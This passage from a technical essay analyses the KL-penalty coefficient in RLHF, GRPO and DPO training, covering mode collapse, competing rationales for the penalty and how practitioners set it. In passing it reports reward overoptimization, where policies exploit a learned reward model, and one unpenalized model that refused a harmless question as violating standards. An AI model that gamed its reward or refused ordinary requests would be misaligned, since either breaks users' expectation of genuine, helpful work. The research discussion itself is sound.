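These figures assume that the reward is still on the Bradley–Terry scale, and often it isn't. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have variance 1. If the original scores had a standard deviation of 2, a rescaled advantage of 0.1 was originally 0.2, and people would prefer the better response 55 percent of the time. GRPO in its original form divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, so the effective KL coefficient changes from prompt to prompt. But rescaling is unlikely to explain the bottom row, because the developer would have to divide every score by 1,000 for β = 0.001 to have the same effect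 as β = 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, make this exponential the center of their argument. They ask what policy would result from unlimited compute and perfect optimization, and answer that at commonly used settings it would often have little variety. Their analysis starts from the log odds of two responses under the tilted reference:

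log[π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r₁ − r₂)/β

If the reference policy assigns both responses equal probability, only the reward term distinguishes them, and a small β turns a slight reward advantage into near certainty. If the higher-reward response is less probable under the reference policy, the reward and reference terms cancel at a single value of β. In one simulation, a good response had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log probability of −4.05, while another had a reward of 1.0 and a reference log probability of −5.95. The terms cancel at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. As predicted, the trained policy's more probable response changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

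A multiplier of e¹⁰⁰ is less alarming than it looks in a three-response example, because the same formula applies it to prior odds that can also be extreme. The reference policy's probabilities for two particular 100-token responses can easily differ by a factor of e⁵⁰. Tied responses keep their original proportions, so the problem is limited to finely graded rewards, such as a reward model's scores, where exact ties are rare.

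*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. In its proof, the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability and an exponential is never zero, so the optimal policy also gives every response nonzero probability. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is very weak. In the three-response example with β = 0.1, response A has a probability of about 10⁻¹², so it would almost never be sampled.

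### How close training gets

Ziegler and colleagues ran the most direct check of whether RL reaches the optimum. They used a 124-million-parameter model and a reward they knew exactly, a classifier's log odds that a text was a positive review, so errors in a learned reward model couldn't affect the result. For each prompt, they sampled many continuations from the reference policy and reweighted them by exp(r/β) to estimate the average reward of the tilted reference. They repeated this for different values of β to find the best achievable reward at each KL, then compared PPO's results with that curve.

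After 2 million continuations, the amount of training in the paper's main experiments, PPO was still well below the curve. Longer training closed most of the gap. So PPO could get close to the optimum with a small model writing 24 tokens at a time, but the main experiments probably ended too early to do so.

The comparison covers only modest KL distances because reweighting needs roughly e^KL samples per prompt to find the high-weight responses, or about 22,000 at 10 nats and nearly 500 million at 20. The reward of Ziegler and colleagues' policies kept rising at larger distances, where estimating the optimum would have taken too many samples.

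A small gap in reward can also hide a big gap between distributions. Since any policy scores below the optimum by β times its divergence from the tilted reference, a policy at the same KL from the reference model with an average reward lower by δ satisfies

KL(π‖π\*) = δ/β

A shortfall of 0.1 means a divergence of 0.1 nats at β = 1, 5 nats at β = 0.02 and 100 nats at β = 0.001. So with a small β, a run can look almost optimal on a reward chart and still produce text very different from the posterior's.

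The square-root relation between reward and KL, which Korbak and colleagues left unexplained, is a poor test of whether trained models match the posterior. The tilted reference follows it when rewards are normally distributed, but so does almost any small change in the policy, according to a simpler explanation from the researchers who reported the relation. The starting model was never optimized for the reward, so a small change generally alters the average reward in proportion to the size of the change. KL is at its minimum of zero at the starting model, so it grows with the square of the change.

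To see what this leaves open, write the new policy as π_ref · (1 + εg), where ε is small and g is a function of the response with mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The KL is then about ε²/2. If s is the standard deviation of the rewards and ρ is the correlation between g and the reward, the average reward rises by ερs, so

reward gain ≈ ρ · s · √(2·KL)

The tilted reference has ρ = 1, the steepest possible slope. A policy whose KL comes mostly from irrelevant changes of style also follows a square-root law, but with a lower slope. A straight line on the plot is therefore no evidence that a trained policy matches the posterior, although its slope could be.

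They took the straight line as a sign that most of RLHF stays in this small-change regime. But their runs reached tens of nats, which is a huge change in the probability of a whole response, though it may still be a small change at each of several hundred tokens.

Their trained policies were far from the posterior that their β nominally defines. They used β = 0.001 and the KL typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward, and they suspected it was unnecessary. If rewards were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the posterior at that β would be 500,000 nats from the initial policy. A policy at 50 nats could at best resemble the posterior for β = 0.1, a hundred times the value they set. No real reward distribution stays normal as far out as 500,000 nats, but the runs plainly ended long before β determined where they settled.

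### Variety and the coefficient

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured how much variety RLHF removes. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first with supervised training and then with PPO at β = 0.05. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries and scored how much the summaries varied in wording, how much they varied in meaning, and how often they contradicted each other. The RLHF model's summaries varied much less in wording and meaning, while the contradiction score hardly changed. In a parallel experiment on OPT models, the largest model's wording score fell from 0.79 after supervised training to 0.07 after RLHF, and its meaning score fell from 0.45 to 0.06.

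The RLHF models' summaries of different posts were also somewhat more alike. Drawing 16 samples from the supervised model and keeping the one that the same kind of reward model scored highest didn't have this effect on wording or meaning, so a preference for high-scoring summaries can't be the whole cause. In early tests on instruction following, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in variety, but they suspected that their measures worked poorly on long answers.

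By itself, the loss of variety at β = 0.05 is compatible with the Bayesian account. Stiennon and colleagues' policy with that coefficient ended 19 nats from its starting point, and a posterior that far away can be much narrower than the prior. Changing β is a better test of the account. A larger coefficient moves the tilted reference back toward the supervised model, so it should restore variety.

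Kirk and colleagues tried KL coefficients (β) of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0, hoping to trade some quality for variety. Larger coefficients gave less variety for each post and generally worse summaries. This is hard to reconcile with a policy at its posterior. If the scores had a standard deviation of 1, the posterior at β = 1 would be only about half a nat from the supervised model, and a policy that close has to keep most of the supervised model's probability where it was. Something must have gone wrong in the optimization. A large β multiplies both the penalty and its sampling noise, which might have degraded the updates, but Kirk and colleagues didn't look for the cause. One sweep on one task is too little evidence to conclude that a stronger penalty usually reduces variety.

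### When equally good answers disappear

Responses with equal rewards give a cleaner test, because the ratio of their probabilities should stay the same as in the reference model at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation, where a response that began 15 times as likely as an equally rewarded one was still 15 times as likely after training.

The result was different with a language model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 in a specified format, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. They used several random seeds and KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.03. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favored.

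GX-Chen and colleagues present this as the penalized objective working as designed, since it never favors the rarer of two equally good answers. That explains why the policy doesn't move toward an even split, but not why the less common number disappears. All of these runs had the same target ratio of 1s to 2s, so the runs that kept both numbers and the runs that kept only one can't all have reached it.

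The posterior is sensible in this case, but the objective gives the policy very little incentive to reach it. Suppose the base model splits its valid answers 60 to 40. A policy that always gives the more common answer adds ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, to the KL. At β = 0.001, this lowers the objective by about 0.0005, compared with a reward of 1 for a valid answer.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a force in the other direction. They analyze exact gradient training on the average reward, with no KL term, for the same simple kind of policy that Huang, Jiang and colleagues used to show coverage collapse. For outcomes i and j with probabilities p and advantages a,

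rate of change of log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

If two outcomes are equally good and better than average, the more common one gets the larger push. That makes it more common still, so the next push is larger again. For example, suppose a policy gives one correct answer a probability of 6 percent, another correct answer 4 percent, and a wrong answer 90 percent. Solving the equations shows that the first answer goes from 1.5 times as likely as the second to about 12 times by the time the policy is 99 percent correct, and about 36 times at 99.9 percent. The tilted reference keeps the ratio at 1.5.

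Sinha and colleagues' theorem doesn't support their broad conclusion that collapse is inevitable under expected return, whatever the optimization algorithm. The idealized update from the trust-region section, which multiplies each probability by exp(r/η), also maximizes expected return, but it leaves the ratio between tied answers unchanged. The drift comes from combining this objective with ordinary gradient steps. A KL penalty changes the objective so that the answer whose share has grown the most receives the largest penalty. Sinha and colleagues accept that the penalty opposes collapse, but argue that it needs careful tuning to do so.

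Their remedy is to divide each reward by the current probability of its outcome. This cancels the factor p in the update, so the policy can settle where probabilities are proportional to rewards. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO found one and the corrected version found all four. The method estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency in the group of samples. If every response in the group counts as a different outcome, all the rewards get the same correction and it has no effect, so the method suits tasks where many responses share a final answer.

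Making each response's probability proportional to its reward is also a questionable target for RLHF. In the three-response example, rewards of 0, 1 and 3 would give A, B and C probabilities of 0, 25 and 75 percent, regardless of the reference policy. Adding 10 to every reward would change these to 29, 32 and 38 percent, even though it leaves a Bradley–Terry model's predictions unchanged.

Even a perfect optimizer can miss the posterior if the network can't represent it. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works this out for right-or-wrong rewards. As β approaches zero, the tilted reference approaches the "filtered model", the reference policy restricted to correct responses. Now compare two policies that the network can represent. The objective favors the second over the first by

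(gain in accuracy) − β · (extra KL)

With a small enough β, any gain in accuracy outweighs any loss of variety. A network can easily memorize one correct response, which makes it almost perfectly accurate. Spreading probability over all the correct responses in the right proportions is harder because it requires coordinated choices at every token, and for some correctness checks no standard language model can do it exactly. Dymetman concludes that lowering β tends to push training toward a few memorized responses, but calls this a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

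To illustrate it, Dymetman used sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, that counted as correct if the first and last tokens matched. The policy conditioned only on the previous token, so it had no direct way to match the last token to the first. At β = 0.2 it made them match by copying the previous token each time, putting 97 percent of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1 it put 97 percent on 000 alone. The filtered model would have given about half its probability to the other six correct sequences.

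Other policies with the same restriction came much closer to the filtered model, but the one that minimized the forward KL was correct only 39 percent of the time, barely above the base model's 35 percent. When Dymetman removed the restriction, so that the policy could represent the target exactly, training at a small β still collapsed because the early push for accuracy moved the policy toward a single answer before it could get near the filtered model. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

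Real language models can look back at the whole text, so the toy example can't be used to estimate how far they are from the posterior. Dymetman cites more direct evidence from several studies in which RL with checkable rewards made a model's single answers more accurate but made it less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, sometimes less likely than the base model. The posterior raises the odds of a correct response on every problem the reference policy can solve, so it should be more likely than that policy to succeed in any number of attempts. Some of the loss may come from poor generalization to new problems, but the models in these studies can't match the posterior on the problems where they fall behind the base model.

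### Wrong target or failed inference?

A defender of the Bayesian rationale can accept all of these results and blame each on either a bad target posterior or a failure to reach a good one. A β of 0.001 with finely graded scores defines a posterior that hardly anyone would choose, and better optimization would make the result worse. With right-or-wrong rewards, the same β defines a reasonable posterior, but the model that outputs only 1s has failed to reach it. A developer would need to change the reward or β in the first case and the training method in the second.

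GX-Chen et al. and Dymetman both recommend treating KL-penalized RL as matching a target distribution, so neither rejects the view. Dymetman suggests that developers choose the share of correct responses they want and calculate β from it. A target of 90 percent requires β = 0.23 if the base model is right 10 percent of the time and β = 0.45 if it is right half the time.

GX-Chen and colleagues redesign the target itself. Their method picks an anchor z, the response with the highest reference probability among those whose reward passes a threshold. Every other response y above the threshold then gets the reward

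r(z) + β log[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]

Substituting this into the tilted reference cancels π_ref(y), so all the good responses become equally likely. In the task with 1s and 2s, many runs produced both numbers about equally often. On open-ended questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 1.45 on a separate reward model, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. It averaged 4.1 distinct kinds of answer to GRPO's 4.0, a difference well within the margin of error.

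The success with 1s and 2s also blurs the defender's distinction, because those runs had been failing to reach a target that already included both numbers, and changing the target fixed them. Dymetman's restricted policy also blurs it. The target was reasonable and the optimizer worked, but the best available policy under the reverse KL was a bad one. The defender can count this as a failure of inference, because approximating a posterior with too limited a family is a familiar problem in statistics. But the KL-penalized objective still creates the problem through the way it ranks the available policies.

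The reply defends the mathematics and gives developers a useful way to diagnose a bad model, but it offers little support for Korbak and colleagues' stronger claim that matching a distribution accounts for RLHF's success. Many useful models seem to be far from the posterior for their configured β, and some would probably be worse if they reached it. If so, their quality depends partly on where training stopped, which the other two rationales explain more easily.

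The reply also risks excusing any result, because a defender can always blame either the target or the training. A developer could prevent this by fixing the reward and β in advance and measuring the trained model against them. If the model matches the posterior, plotting the change in log odds against the difference in reward for many pairs of responses to the same prompt should give a straight line with slope 1/β. A straight line with a different slope would mean that the model had reached the posterior for some other β, and widely scattered points would mean that it wasn't close to any of them. None of the language-model experiments above made this measurement. At β = 0.001 the test would be demanding, because a policy at the right KL has to come within 0.001 of the best reward possible at that KL to be within one nat of the posterior.

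## How practitioners choose the coefficient

With learned rewards, developers usually either choose how far the policy may move from the reference model and set β accordingly, or train with several values of β and keep the one that gives the best model. Developers rarely start with a posterior they want the model to match.

### Choosing a distance

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore fixed the KL they wanted and let a controller adjust β:

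error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used a target of 8 nats for a small model learning to write positive text. Suppose β is 0.1 and the measured KL is 9 nats. The error is 0.125, and β rises by a tenth of that, or 1.25%, to 0.10125. At 12 nats the error would be 0.5, but it is capped at 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.102. At this maximum rate β takes 35 updates to double. A run of 2 million samples in batches of 1,024 has nearly 2,000 updates, so β has plenty of time to reach a suitable value.

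With this procedure, training determines β. Multiplying every reward by ten wouldn't change the target, and the controller would settle at a β about ten times as large. But the same target in nats allows less divergence per token in longer responses. Eight nats is a third of a nat per token for Ziegler and colleagues' 24-token continuations, but 0.008 nats per token for a 1,000-token response.

Setting a target KL and adjusting β to reach it suits the reliability rationale, since a developer can choose a distance at which the reward model still seems trustworthy. It also suits the version of the trust-region rationale that confines the policy to a ball around the starting model. It suits the Bayesian rationale less well, because it fixes the distance between posterior and prior in advance and then adjusts the weight of the evidence to match. The Bayesian rationale also has trouble with the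 reason for using a controller, which is that runs with the same β can end at different KLs depending on the seed. The penalized objective has a single optimum for each β, so those runs can't all have reached it.

### Sweeping β against human ratings

Ouyang and colleagues kept β constant within each run. They trained policies with different coefficients, and labelers rated the responses from 1 to 7. Ratings were poor at coefficients of 0 and 2 and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. The InstructGPT models used 0.02.

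This sweep is easier to interpret than most because the rewards stayed on the Bradley–Terry scale. Before RL, Ouyang and colleagues only shifted the scores so that human demonstrations averaged zero, which doesn't change the tilted reference. If the right target gave a single person's preference the same weight as the reference policy, the best β would be 1. The best values were 50 to 100 times smaller. A Bayesian can treat 1/β as an adjustable weight on the evidence, but then human ratings determine that weight rather than Bayes' rule.

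The poor result at β = 0 is also a problem for the trust-region rationale. These runs used PPO with clipping at 0.2 and made only one pass over each batch. Those limits evidently weren't enough over 256,000 responses, though a lower learning rate or a shorter run might have been. Ouyang and colleagues swept the learning rate separately, so their results don't show whether the best β would have changed with it. The ratings also don't show whether the unpenalized policy exploited the reward model or just trained badly.

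They also tested whether the penalty could preserve skills the model already had. They measured KL from the pretrained GPT model, left out the extra training on ordinary text, and raised β as far as 2 on a 1.3-billion-parameter policy. The reward dropped a lot, and the policy still did worse on reading-comprehension benchmarks. No coefficient they tried prevented this decline as well as training on ordinary text did.

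### When a small β lowers the reward

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) ran a similar sweep in *SuperHF* but judged the results by reward. They were comparing PPO with their own simpler method, using 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models. The table shows the average reward at the end of each PPO run.

| β | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
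| Reward | −2.86 | −2.84 | −2.84 | −2.77 | −2.24 | −1.85 | −2.07 | −2.21 | −2.18 | −2.13 |

Overoptimization can't explain the low scores on the left, because it would have raised the proxy reward, and these scores are close to proxy rewards. They come from a second reward model that tended to agree with the one used in training. Mukobi and colleagues attribute the low scores to unstable training, the problem a trust region is supposed to solve.

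The peak's exact location is uncertain. Each score averages 400 responses, and individual scores from the RLHF model had a standard deviation of about 1.8, so sampling error alone is about 0.09, compared with a gap of 0.22 between β = 0.2 and β = 0.25. All the other settings also came from the best run, which used β = 0.2, and a smaller coefficient might have worked with a lower learning rate or a larger batch.

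A sweep judged by reward can also miss overoptimization. When GPT-4 compared responses from eight models, both RLHF models rated poorly, and Mukobi and colleagues suspected reward overoptimization.

SuperHF samples 16 responses to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward, and trains the model to imitate it while penalizing divergence from the starting model. Removing the penalty raised the reward but made the responses nearly identical. Asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, an unpenalized model replied that the conversation violated community standards. With a coefficient of 0.35, the model earned slightly less reward and kept almost all of the starting model's variety. So the penalty stabilized PPO but preserved variety in SuperHF, although both methods used the same reward model. The comparison is imperfect because SuperHF penalizes the forward KL.

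Mukobi and colleagues explicitly adopt Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian view and derive their method from it, but they still chose their coefficients by looking at reward, stability and variety.

### Coefficients close to zero

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta used β = 0.01 for its open chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.005 for those with 34 and 70 billion. Meta also whitened the reward model's scores (rescaled them to mean 0 and variance 1), partly to balance them against the penalty. It's not obvious why a larger policy should need a smaller coefficient. The reliability rationale gives little reason for one, because Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that policy size hardly changed the KL at which gold reward peaked.

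The team that compared two reward models in a split-data test chose an even lower coefficient, β = 0.001, after trying a variety of settings. At that value, the penalty typically subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward and seemed possibly unnecessary.

Other settings restrained the policy. The learning rate was one hundredth of the pretraining rate, PPO's updates were clipped at 0.2, and some experiments reused each batch several times because this made training steadier. This fits the trust-region prediction that other controls can replace the penalty. But those controls didn't make the reward model reliable, since the two reward models' scores still drifted apart during training.

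### Practice and defaults in 2026

Practitioners have largely abandoned the adaptive controller. TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models, used to include one, but a rewrite removed it, according to RLHF Book. Lambert says practitioners now use a small constant β, or no penalty in many reasoning recipes. The open-instruct codebase, for example, uses a constant β of 0.05.

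The default β differs between libraries, even for the same algorithm. EasyDeL sets β to 0.04 for GRPO, the value in the original DeepSeekMath paper. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation gives a default of zero and explains that several recent studies found the penalty inessential and that omitting it has become common practice. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* also lists a default of zero and mentions that this saves memory and time. For reproducing the reasoning stages of DeepSeek-R1, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives an example with β = 0.001 and responses of up to 32,768 tokens.

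The studies that Hugging Face cites, including DAPO, trained reasoning models. But the default of β = 0 applies to every GRPO run, and the trainer accepts both learned reward models and answer checkers. A developer who switches from checking answers to scoring them with a reward model therefore keeps β = 0 unless they change it, even though the reliability rationale implies that a learned reward model needs a KL penalty.

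By default, TRL also makes only one update per batch, so the policy being updated is the same one that generated the responses. Every probability ratio is therefore 1, and PPO-style clipping has no effect. Under these defaults, with no reference penalty either, the policy is limited only by the learning rate and the length of the run, plus a correction for differences between the generation and training programs if the two are separate.

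Developers also use the KL as a diagnostic. According to *RLHF Book*, they watch its curve during training, and a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. Measuring the KL doesn't require penalizing it, and the healthy run with β = 0 mentioned earlier still recorded it. An earlier version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* listed the KL among the standard metrics with no condition on β, but TRL now records it only if β is nonzero. Turning off the penalty in TRL therefore also removes the most direct measure of how far the policy has moved.

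When the penalty is weak, the choice of checkpoint matters more. Llama 2's developers used held-out prompts to decide when to stop each run. To compare candidate models, they first used scores from their latest reward models, which was quick and inexpensive, and then had people evaluate the major versions. They also checked the scores against a more general reward model trained on open datasets, in case their own had stopped tracking human preferences. They saw no such divergence across five rounds of RLHF and suspected that repeatedly updating the models had helped prevent it. These practices fit the reliability rationale, but they use evaluation and fresh data to do what β is meant to do under that rationale. Gao and colleagues' experiments also suggested that stopping at the right point can sometimes replace the penalty.

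### β in direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward model, but it still has a β. For a pair of responses, let z be the log of the policy's probability ratio between the preferred and the rejected response, and let γ be the same quantity for the reference policy. DPO then predicts that a person will choose the preferred response with probability

σ(β(z − γ))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). To predict a 73 percent preference, β(z − γ) has to equal 1. With β = 1, the policy must change the log ratio by 1 nat from its reference value. With β = 0.1 it must change it by 10, and with β = 0.01 by 100. So β determines how far the policy has to move to express a given preference.

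DPO fits the policy directly to human choices, so there is no separately fitted reward to rescale before training the policy. This removes one obstacle to comparing coefficients, but researchers still have to find the best value. They generally sweep β, as in the seven-value sweeps of DPO and related methods described earlier, and compare win rates at the KL each model reaches.

Several methods change β during training. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier one, β-DPO, which chooses a coefficient for each batch from the gaps between the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses. The coefficient therefore depends on which examples share a batch. The paper also describes TR-DPO, another earlier method, which keeps β constant and periodically updates the reference policy (a reference reset).

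Lee and colleagues' method, ε-DPO, chooses β separately for each pair. It considers a slightly smaller coefficient, β/(1 + ε), and a slightly larger one, β/(1 − ε), and estimates how the policy would rank the pair under each. Training two more models would cost too much, so the method extrapolates from the current ones. A logit is the unnormalized log probability that a network gives to a token. For the smaller β, the estimate is

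(1 + ε) × (policy's logits) − ε × (reference policy's logits)

which exaggerates what training has changed so far. For the larger β, the estimate moves the policy's logits back toward the reference's. If the preferred response's lead over the rejected one grows steadily as β falls, ε-DPO uses the smaller coefficient for that pair. If the lead grows steadily as β rises, it uses the larger one, and otherwise it leaves β alone. The average of the choices in a batch becomes the starting β for the next batch.

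When each response is one token long, the extrapolated log ratio is z + ε(z − γ). The method therefore lowers β exactly when z is greater than γ, meaning training has already moved this pair in the right direction. It raises β when training has moved the pair in the wrong direction. Normalization at each token complicates this for longer responses, but the tendency should be similar. On chat benchmarks, ε-DPO outperformed β-DPO, TR-DPO and most other variants of DPO.

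Lee and colleagues justify these adjustments with the trust-region rationale. They treat β as the Lagrange multiplier for a region around the reference policy and argue that one fixed region may not suit every example. However, they also report that the adjustments reflect how confused the model is about a pair, and trusting confusing comparisons less is closer to the reliability rationale. A Bayesian could describe this as giving noisy evidence less weight, but the posterior for a prompt needs one β for all its responses. If pairs of responses to the same prompt have different coefficients, training may have no single tilted reference as its target.

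### Why the numbers don't compare

A reader who lines up published coefficients will find values from 0.001 to 0.4, but the same number can mean quite different things.

| Recipe | β | Treatment of the reward | Place of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.02 | Shifted | Reward |
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | 0.01 | Whitened | Reward |
| Llama 2, 34B and 70B | 0.005 | Whitened | Reward |
| PPO runs in the SuperHF work | 0.2 | Whitened | Reward |
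| DeepSeekMath | 0.04 | Divided by each group's standard deviation | Loss |

Whitening changes the exchange rate between reward and KL. If the raw scores have a standard deviation of s, the whitened objective is

r/s − β KL = (1/s)(r − sβ KL)

apart from a constant. A coefficient of β on whitened scores therefore has the same effect as sβ on raw scores. If Llama 2's raw scores had a standard deviation of 2, its 0.01 would match InstructGPT's 0.02.

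In GRPO, the standard deviation s varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose a group has 16 responses with rewards of 1 or 0. If half are correct, s is 0.5, and β = 0.04 acts like 0.02 on the raw reward. If only one is correct, s is 0.24, and the same β acts like 0.01. So hard and easy prompts get a weaker penalty, relative to the reward, than prompts of medium difficulty. TRL lets developers turn this scaling off or use the standard deviation of the whole batch instead.

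The effect of the division depends on where the penalty is applied. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss, so the division rescales only the reward. If a program instead subtracts the penalty from the reward before dividing, both terms are rescaled together and their balance stays the same. When PPO clips a token's update, it removes the gradient from a penalty in the reward along with the reward's own, because both are part of the advantage. A penalty in the loss is outside the clipped term, so its gradient remains. These differences are in addition to the biased gradients that Shah and colleagues found in several of the combinations.

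Response length also causes confusion. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* distinguishes a penalty on the whole response from one applied at each token. Ouyang and colleagues apply it at each token, as does *OpenRLHF* (2024), a widely used training framework, and both give overoptimization as the reason. The per-token penalties sum to the usual log ratio for the whole response. But if a program averages the penalty over tokens without averaging the reward, the penalty gets weaker as responses get longer. For a 1,000-token response, a coefficient of 0.05 on the average is equivalent to 0.00005 on the sum. GRPO's original loss averages both terms, so their balance within a response doesn't change, although each token in a long response counts for less.

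SuperHF's own method uses the reward only to select responses. Its coefficient weighs the KL penalty against an imitation loss, so it isn't measured in reward per nat.

### What developers respond to when they set β

If developers took the Bayesian rationale literally, they would calculate β from the quality of the evidence. Several of these teams had some of the necessary measurements, but none used them to calculate β. Mukobi and colleagues found that their reward model was well calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities matched how often people agreed. The team that used β = 0.001 found the same for reward models trained only on helpfulness, but found that those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. Llama 2's developers found that their reward scores tracked annotators' ratings on a seven-point scale.

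Calibration on familiar responses wouldn't be enough for the reliability rationale anyway, since that rationale concerns responses the policy hasn't written yet. The correlation-based penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues is closer to a usable formula, but it requires an estimate of that correlation and applies to the chi-squared divergence rather than KL, and the recipes described here don't use it.

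Under the trust-region rationale, developers should tune β together with the learning rate, batch size and number of updates. Mukobi and colleagues varied β, the learning rate and the batch size across hundreds of PPO runs because training was so fragile. Of these runs, 37 percent diverged and only 15 percent increased the reward. But they didn't publish how the best β changed with the other two settings. Ouyang and colleagues varied β and the learning rate in separate experiments. Libraries treat the settings as independent in their defaults. Unsloth, for example, lists a clipping range of 0.2 alongside β = 0.

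Practitioners most often try a few values and keep the one with the best measured quality. The reliability rationale describes this procedure best when quality is measured independently of the reward model, as with InstructGPT's human ratings, because developers are then looking for the peak of gold reward. If they measure quality by the reward model's own score, the sweep can find the most stable setting but not that peak.

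However, tuning β by results is weak evidence about what the penalty is for. Someone who believes the penalty represents a prior could still sweep β, because generalized Bayesian updating doesn't fix the weight on the evidence. Someone who believes in a trust region could sweep it because nobody knows how noisy the updates will be. Engineers tune many settings by trial and error, including the learning rate, whose purpose nobody disputes.

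Finding out what changes the best value of β would give stronger evidence of what the penalty does. A developer could repeat a sweep of β at several learning rates and with reward models trained on different amounts of data, judging every run by fresh human ratings. With the other factor held fixed, the best β should fall as the learning rate falls if the penalty mainly steadies training, or as the reward model's training data grows if the penalty mainly guards against the reward model's errors. The published sweeps vary β alone, so they can't separate these effects.
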